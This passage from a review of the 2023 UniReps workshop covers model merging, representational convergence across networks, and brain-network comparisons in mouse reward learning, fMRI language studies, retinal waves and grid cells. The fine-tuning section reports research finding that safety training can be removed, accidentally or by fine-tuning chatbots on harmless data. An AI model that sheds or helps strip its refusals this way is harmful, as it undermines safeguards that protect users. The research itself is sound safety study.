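3. Pair off the most correlated units, then the most correlated of those left, and so on until there are $n$ pairs. Average each pair into one new unit.
4. Adjust the next layer of each network so that it takes its inputs from the new units, and repeat.
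5. If the later layers are too different, stop early and leave them separate, so that the merged network splits into two branches.

If step 2 allowed only pairs from different networks, this would be the same as reordering one network's units and averaging.

Stoica and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on separate sets of 200 ImageNet classes. They then asked the merged network to choose among all the classes at once. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

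| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One original network (average) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
| Git Re-Basin | 46.2 | 40.9 | 3.1 |
| A stronger reordering method | 58.4 | 42.8 | 8.6 |
| ZipIt!, all layers merged | 79.1 | 54.9 | 8.6 |
| ZipIt!, some layers merged | 83.8 | 70.2 | 60.9 |
| Both networks run separately | 87.4 | 73.5 | 63.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a fully merged network no larger than either original comes within nine percentage points of the accuracy of running both. On ImageNet, full merging fails. The 60.9% accuracy there comes from a network with only 10 of its 50 layers merged, which uses 10% less computation than running the two originals. Merging 22 layers saves about 22%, but accuracy drops to 55.8%.

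The difference seems to come from spare capacity. Stoica and colleagues used CIFAR networks four and eight times the normal width, which have many near-duplicate units. In narrower networks, ZipIt! did no better than reordering. The workshop abstract reports an improvement of 20–50 percentage points over earlier methods, and the longer paper, the source of the figures above, reports 20–60. The top of the range depends on leaving most layers unmerged.

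### How universal is the similarity?

Merging would be easier if all networks learned similar things, and two of the extended abstracts suggested that image networks do. Guth and Ménard (2023), in *On the universality of neural codes in vision*, found that networks trained on different sets of images have similar summary statistics for their weights. They concluded that there is a universal neural code for natural images. Scheidt and Hansen (2023), in *Universality of intrinsic dimension of latent representations across models*, studied intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe where the representations lie. For example, points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the circle lies in a plane. In three image Transformers, the intrinsic dimension differed between CIFAR classes but was the same across networks, regardless of their size or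 pretraining.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two networks can have the same value on a summary measure such as dimension and still arrange the stimuli differently. A circle and the outline of a square, for example, both have dimension 1.

In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared the representations themselves in language models with seven billion parameters (weights). Using questions from a common-sense test and a code-writing test, they found that some models differed substantially from others. They also warned that similarity scores can easily lead to false conclusions. The three papers studied different kinds of network and measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other.

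In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made the much bolder claim, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network is trained only on images and another only on text. They reasoned that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that large networks are more likely to learn them.

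To test this, Huh and his co-authors took captioned images, found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many were the same. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models. But the highest share was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is far above chance, and they left open whether it counts as strong alignment.

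On this view, Klabunde's models may have been too small to converge. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with any one pair of networks, so the later tests matter more. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the latent spaces of different text models without any matched examples. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones. This is strong evidence for a shared geometry, because without matched examples the method has little else to rely on. But the models were all text models, which learn from much the same kind of data.

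The most damaging criticism is about measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when the underlying similarity hasn't changed. They shuffled which stimulus goes with which response to estimate how high a score would be by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from scores that depend on the overall arrangement of items, but the similarity in which items are neighbours remained. Kornblith had made a similar distinction between local and global structure at the workshop.

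That is probably the best current reading of the evidence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2026, cites Klabunde's workshop paper.

### What fine-tuning changes

In *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared networks before and after fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adapt a model or make it safer. They used small artificial tasks so that they could check for a capability by removing parts of the network or reading information out of its representations. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capabilities and usually just added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. When further fine-tuning made a hidden capability useful again, the network recovered it within a few training steps. Jain and colleagues warned that someone could therefore accidentally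 remove a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a seemingly unrelated purpose. Artificial tasks can't show how often this happens in practice, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had reported in October 2023 that fine-tuning commercial chatbots on harmless data could weaken their refusals of harmful requests.

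## Accepted papers on brains, and how far the two fields met

Brains are harder to study than artificial networks because researchers can only record a sample of neurons or take a blurry scan, and they can't rerun a brain's development. Several studies at the workshop compared brains with artificial systems, and some reveal much more than others about why the two are alike.

### Reward in the mouse striatum

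In the usual version of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, a system stores the average reward it expects in each situation. When a reward arrives, the system adjusts that average by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the actual reward minus the expected one. Neuroscientists have long thought that dopamine neurons carry this error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that stores the averages. Distributional reinforcement learning, which has done very well in machine learning, learns the probability of every possible reward instead of just the average. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Mammalian Brain*, by Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, tested whether mice do the same.

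One way to learn a distribution is to have many predictors that react unequally to good and bad surprises. After a reward $r$, predictor $V$ changes by $\alpha^+(r-V)$ if the reward was better than predicted and by $\alpha^-(r-V)$ if it was worse. Suppose an odour signals 2 or 6 microlitres of water with equal probability. The predictor settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$\alpha^+(6-V)=\alpha^-(V-2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=2+4\tau,\quad \tau=\frac{\alpha^+}{\alpha^++\alpha^-}$$

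A balanced predictor ($\tau=0.5$) settles at 4, the average. An optimistic one ($\tau=0.75$) settles at 5, and a pessimistic one ($\tau=0.25$) at 3. If another odour always signals 4 microlitres, all three settle at 4. A set of unequal predictors can therefore distinguish the two odours, unlike a system that stores only averages.

For their preprint *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024), Lowet and colleagues trained thirsty mice on six odours. Two signalled no water, two signalled 4 microlitres, and two signalled either 2 or 6 microlitres. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards, so any difference in neural activity between the two was unlikely to reflect preference or movement.

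The researchers recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice and compared the distances between activity patterns, much as in RSA. Two odours with the same reward distribution produced more similar patterns than two odours with the same average but different variance. A decoder trained to tell one variable odour from one fixed odour also worked on the other pair. The effect was fairly small. The direction that separated fixed from variable odours accounted for 10% of the variance across odours, compared with 73% for the direction that separated rewarded from unrewarded odours. Few single neurons tracked variance, so the information was mostly in the pattern across neurons.

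Before training began, the researchers also destroyed dopamine neurons that supply one side of the striatum in five mice. That side still encoded the average reward, but it distinguished fixed from variable odours less well. The striatum's two main cell types, D1 and D2, respond to dopamine in opposite ways. D1 cells mostly encoded the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 cells the lower end. Switching either type on or off with light changed the mice's licking in the pattern the researchers' model predicted.

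The final version, published in *Nature* (Lowet et al., 2025), reports the same main findings. These findings are much better evidence for a shared algorithm than a high similarity score would be, because damaging the proposed mechanism damaged the representation. They don't settle which version of the algorithm the brain uses, since a closely related model based on quantiles fitted about equally well. The mice also never had to make a choice that depended on the variance, so it's unclear what they use it for.

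### Language models and brain scans

In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) studied instruction tuning, which helps turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on instructions and good responses. They tested 25 models from the T5 and LLaMA families, 8 base and 17 instruction-tuned, with 77 million to 33 billion parameters.

The models processed text that people had read or heard in an fMRI scanner. The data came from three existing datasets, with five to nine people per experiment. One group had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words per second. For each layer of a model, the researchers fitted a linear regression from the layer's activity to the brain responses. They then predicted responses left out of the fit and correlated the predictions with the actual responses. A model's "brain alignment" was the correlation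 for its best layer.

Instruction tuning raised this score by 6.2% on average, and by 3.8% to 8.0% depending on the dataset. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing, possibly because they were already close to the limit set by noise in the scans. To find the cause of the gains, Aw and colleagues trained one LLaMA model on a set of instructions and answers, and another copy on the same examples without the instructions. Both improved, but the one trained with instructions improved more, so some of the gain came from training on more text. Instruction tuning didn't improve the match between how improbable each word was according to the model and how long people took to read it.

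The study's earlier title, *Instruction-tuned LLMs with World Knowledge are More Aligned to the Human Brain*, gave more prominence to a second result. Across models, brain alignment correlated at 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and at 0.95 with model size (the logarithm of the number of parameters). Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be more aligned, but this relationship was weaker, with a correlation of −0.54 between alignment and prediction error.

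These correlations show which models are likely to match the scans well, but not why. Larger models usually know more, so the link with knowledge could come entirely from size. The correlation that remains between knowledge and alignment when size is held fixed is

$$\frac{0.81-0.95\,\rho}{\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-\rho^2)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between size and knowledge. If $\rho$ is about 0.85, which is quite plausible, nothing remains. The 25 models are not independent either, since many are tuned versions of the same few base models. To separate the two explanations, one would have to train models of the same size on texts that teach them different amounts about the world. The before-and-after comparison for instruction tuning doesn't have this problem, because a tuned model has the same size as its base model.

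Other work supports the effect of size more than the effect of tuning. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports that larger models predict brain responses better. In *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models' alignment* (2025), later published in *Nature Computational Science*, Gao, Ma and colleagues compared base and tuned models with people's eye movements and fMRI scans during reading. They found that larger models matched the human data better, but instruction tuning didn't help. They compared the models' attention (how strongly each word draws on the others) rather than the activity of whole layers, so the study isn't an exact repeat and doesn't refute the 6% result. But an effect that small, and nearly absent in some large models, may well depend on the method.

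### Learning to see before the eyes open

Before a young mammal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could learn anything useful about photographs from these waves.

They used about 60,000 frames of film from four mouse retinas, and 237,000 simulated frames. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, to give similar representations to consecutive frames of the same wave and different ones to frames from other waves. The training method was SimCLR, which Kornblith had helped develop. They then froze the network and trained only a final linear layer on labelled photographs, in three tasks:

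- sorting CIFAR-10 pictures into their ten classes;
- recognising ten pictures after random shifts;
- recognising the same ten pictures after random changes of colour.

Training on waves helped most with shifted pictures and only slightly with the other two tasks. When the researchers shuffled the frames before training, the network did worse on shifted pictures than one never trained on waves. This makes sense because a wave moves a little between frames, so a network that treats neighbouring frames as similar learns to ignore small movements. The result fits Sanborn's argument that symmetry shapes what networks learn.

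Ligeralde and colleagues also measured capacity, which is how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds of points that belong to different objects. It could range from 0.1 to 2. For shifted copies of a picture, capacity rose from the early layers to the late ones, so the network had learned about movement from the waves. But it had learned almost nothing about kinds of object, since capacity stayed near 0.1 for photographs of the same class, such as different pictures of dogs.

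Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2023), in *ReWaRD*, tried a similar idea with simulated waves only. They generated waves with 4,096 combinations of settings and trained a larger network, ResNet-50, to identify which combination had produced each image. Then they trained the whole network on CIFAR-100 photographs. They also used Brain-Score, a set of tests that compares networks with recordings from the primate visual system. The table gives results after the final training, including the score for V1, the first visual area of the cortex:

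| First training on | CIFAR-100 accuracy | V1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.3% | 0.39 |
| Simulated retinal waves | 72.3% | 0.44 |
| Computer-generated fractals | 71.2% | 0.51 |
| ImageNet photographs | 79.5% | 0.46 |

The waves helped, but fractals helped about as much and gave a better match to V1, even though animals don't see fractals as they develop. So the gain probably comes from structured images in general. With ImageNet as the final task and a higher learning rate, networks without pretraining did best, at 72.4% against 71.8%. Cappell and colleagues also trained the network with a class label for each wave, and acknowledge that learning without labels might be more realistic.

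Both studies suggest that a brain and a network can develop some of the same early features without having seen the same things. Ligeralde and colleagues found no clear difference between real and simulated waves, which points to general properties such as continuity over time. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the approach to transformers, using 160,000 images of waves simulated with settings for chicks.

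### Grid cells and the question of cause

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any point in a regular triangular grid across the floor. Some artificial networks trained to navigate develop units that do the same. This similarity alone doesn't show that brains and networks arrived at grids for the same reason.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others had proposed a "unified theory" of the origin of grid cells. It held that grid cells are the best way to predict the activity of other cells, originally taken to be place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the theory's derivation and checked two of its assumptions.

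Let $P$ be a table of place-cell activity with a row for each position, and $G$ a table of grid-unit activity for the same positions. The network predicts $P$ as $GW$, where $W$ is a table of weights, and training minimises the squared error $\|P-GW\|_F^2$. Assume that the columns of $G$ have length 1 and don't overlap. With the best possible $W$, the error is then

$$\|P\|_F^2-\mathrm{Tr}(G^{\top}\Sigma G),\qquad \Sigma=PP^{\top}$$

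The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each entry of $\Sigma$ measures how similar the place-cell activity is at two positions. To minimise the error, the columns of $G$ must capture the strongest patterns in $\Sigma$, its leading eigenvectors.

These patterns are waves under the first assumption, translation invariance, which means that similarity depends only on the displacement between two positions, not on where they are in the room. The second assumption is that each target cell has a central peak of activity surrounded by a dip, with particular proportions. This shape favours waves of one length, and three such waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a triangular grid. When researchers relaxed these assumptions in earlier simulations, the grids disappeared.

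Schaeffer and colleagues tested the first assumption on place-cell recordings from 320 sessions. For each session, they measured how far $\Sigma$ was from translation invariance in the real cells and in an equally large sample of the artificial place cells used to train networks. The real cells deviated significantly more, with p-values of $5\times10^{-5}$ on one measure and $10^{-87}$ on another. These p-values can't be used to judge whether the deviation is large enough to prevent grids. The leading eigenvectors of the real data weren't periodic, which is more telling.

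The evidence also went against the second assumption, since place cells' firing doesn't have the required dip. In reply to earlier criticism from Schaeffer, Khona and Ila Fiete, the researchers who proposed the theory had suggested that the targets might instead be the inputs to place cells, which can vary without making the cells fire. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore collected published recordings of the voltage inside place cells, and found no dip there either. The theory's proposers had also suggested that the targets might be only the part of the input that comes from grid cells, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no dataset or technique that could test this.

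So the theory may explain why certain trained networks develop grids, but it probably doesn't explain why mammals have them. The networks' grids depend on targets that researchers chose and that the brain doesn't seem to have, a difference that a similarity score could not have revealed because the units look alike. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what grid cells are for, finds that their main properties follow from combining tracking of one's own movement, nonlinear encoding of position and biological constraints.

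### How much of the programme was about biology?

The proceedings volume gives a rough measure of how far neuroscience and machine learning met. Suppose a paper counts as biological if it analyses measurements from people or animals, such as recordings, scans or behaviour, either directly or through a benchmark. Simulated brain data and brain-inspired designs don't count. By this rule, the 24 papers in PMLR's volume divide as follows:

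| Type of paper | Number |
|---|---|
| Clearly uses biological or behavioural data | 3 |
| Borderline | 3 |
| Simulated brain data or a brain-inspired design | 3 |
| Artificial networks only | 15 |

The first three are the two retinal-wave papers and *Multimodal decoding of human brain activity into images and text*, by Matteo Ferrante and colleagues. Ferrante's group used fMRI scans of eight people looking at photographs. They fitted linear regressions from brain activity to the features that image-captioning and image-generating models use, and produced captions and pictures of what each person had seen. The organisers had this practical use in mind when they mentioned fMRI in their preface.

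Three papers are borderline. One introduces Khosla and Williams's soft matching distance, another compares models by the small image changes they predict people will notice, and the third presents a model that reproduces people's difficulty with upside-down faces. Including them brings the total to six, or a quarter of the volume. A paper by Gabor Lengyel and colleagues, in the third group, came close. They developed a method related to RSA for testing whether neurons represent probabilities, but demonstrated it only on simulated V1 activity.

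The workshop included more brain research than appears in the volume, which leaves out the studies of mouse reward, language models and grid cells. Lowet and colleagues, for example, saved their full paper for a journal. Schaeffer and colleagues also presented the grid-cell paper at two other NeurIPS workshops that year.

The speakers were more evenly mixed than the proceedings, with Griffiths and Lampinen from cognitive science and Saxe and Sanborn working on both brains and machines. The reviewers listed by Fumero and colleagues included Aw, Schaeffer, Ferrante and Lengyel, so people who worked with brain data also helped select the papers. Some papers also combined methods from the two fields. Lowet and colleagues tested an idea from machine learning with a comparison from neuroscience, and the retinal-wave study applied a machine learning method to a Berkeley laboratory's recordings.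 But these projects were complete or nearly complete before the workshop met in New Orleans, so they show that some researchers were already working across the two fields, not that the workshop brought them together.

### The later editions

In their preface, the organisers wrote that they had formed a network of students and researchers, and planned seminars and hackathons as well as further workshops. UniReps held its second edition in Vancouver on 14 December 2024, and UniReps held its third in San Diego on 6 December 2025. Dominé and Fumero organised all three. Many of the others who ran or spoke at the later editions had taken part in the first:

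| | Role in 2023 | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Zorah Lähner | Author | Organiser, 2024 and 2025 |
| Alex Williams | Author and reviewer | Organiser, 2025 |
| Bo Zhao | Reviewer | Organiser, 2025 |
| Irene Cannistraci | Reviewer | Programme chair, 2024; proceedings editor, 2025 |
| Valentino Maiorca | Reviewer | Programme chair, 2024 |
| Donato Crisostomi | Programme chair | Organiser, 2024 |
| SueYeon Chung | Author, retinal-wave study | Speaker, 2024 |
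| Meenakshi Khosla | Author and reviewer | Panellist, 2025 |

In 2023, Dominé was the only one of the six organisers based in neuroscience. In 2025, two of the five were, including Williams, who works at New York University's Center for Neural Science. Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of RSA, spoke that year.

The mix of papers changed less. Judging by their titles, four of the 30 papers (13%) in the 2025 *UniReps* volume of Proceedings of Machine Learning Research are about brains or the retina. The share was about the same in 2023, with three clear cases out of 24, although titles are a cruder guide than abstracts.

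The returning names show that people found the workshop worth coming back to, but not that they started new research together. One paper in the 2025 volume, on hidden similarities between networks, is by André Longon, David Klindt and Khosla. Klindt and Khosla had both reviewed for the first edition, but it had more than 150 reviewers, so they may not have met there.
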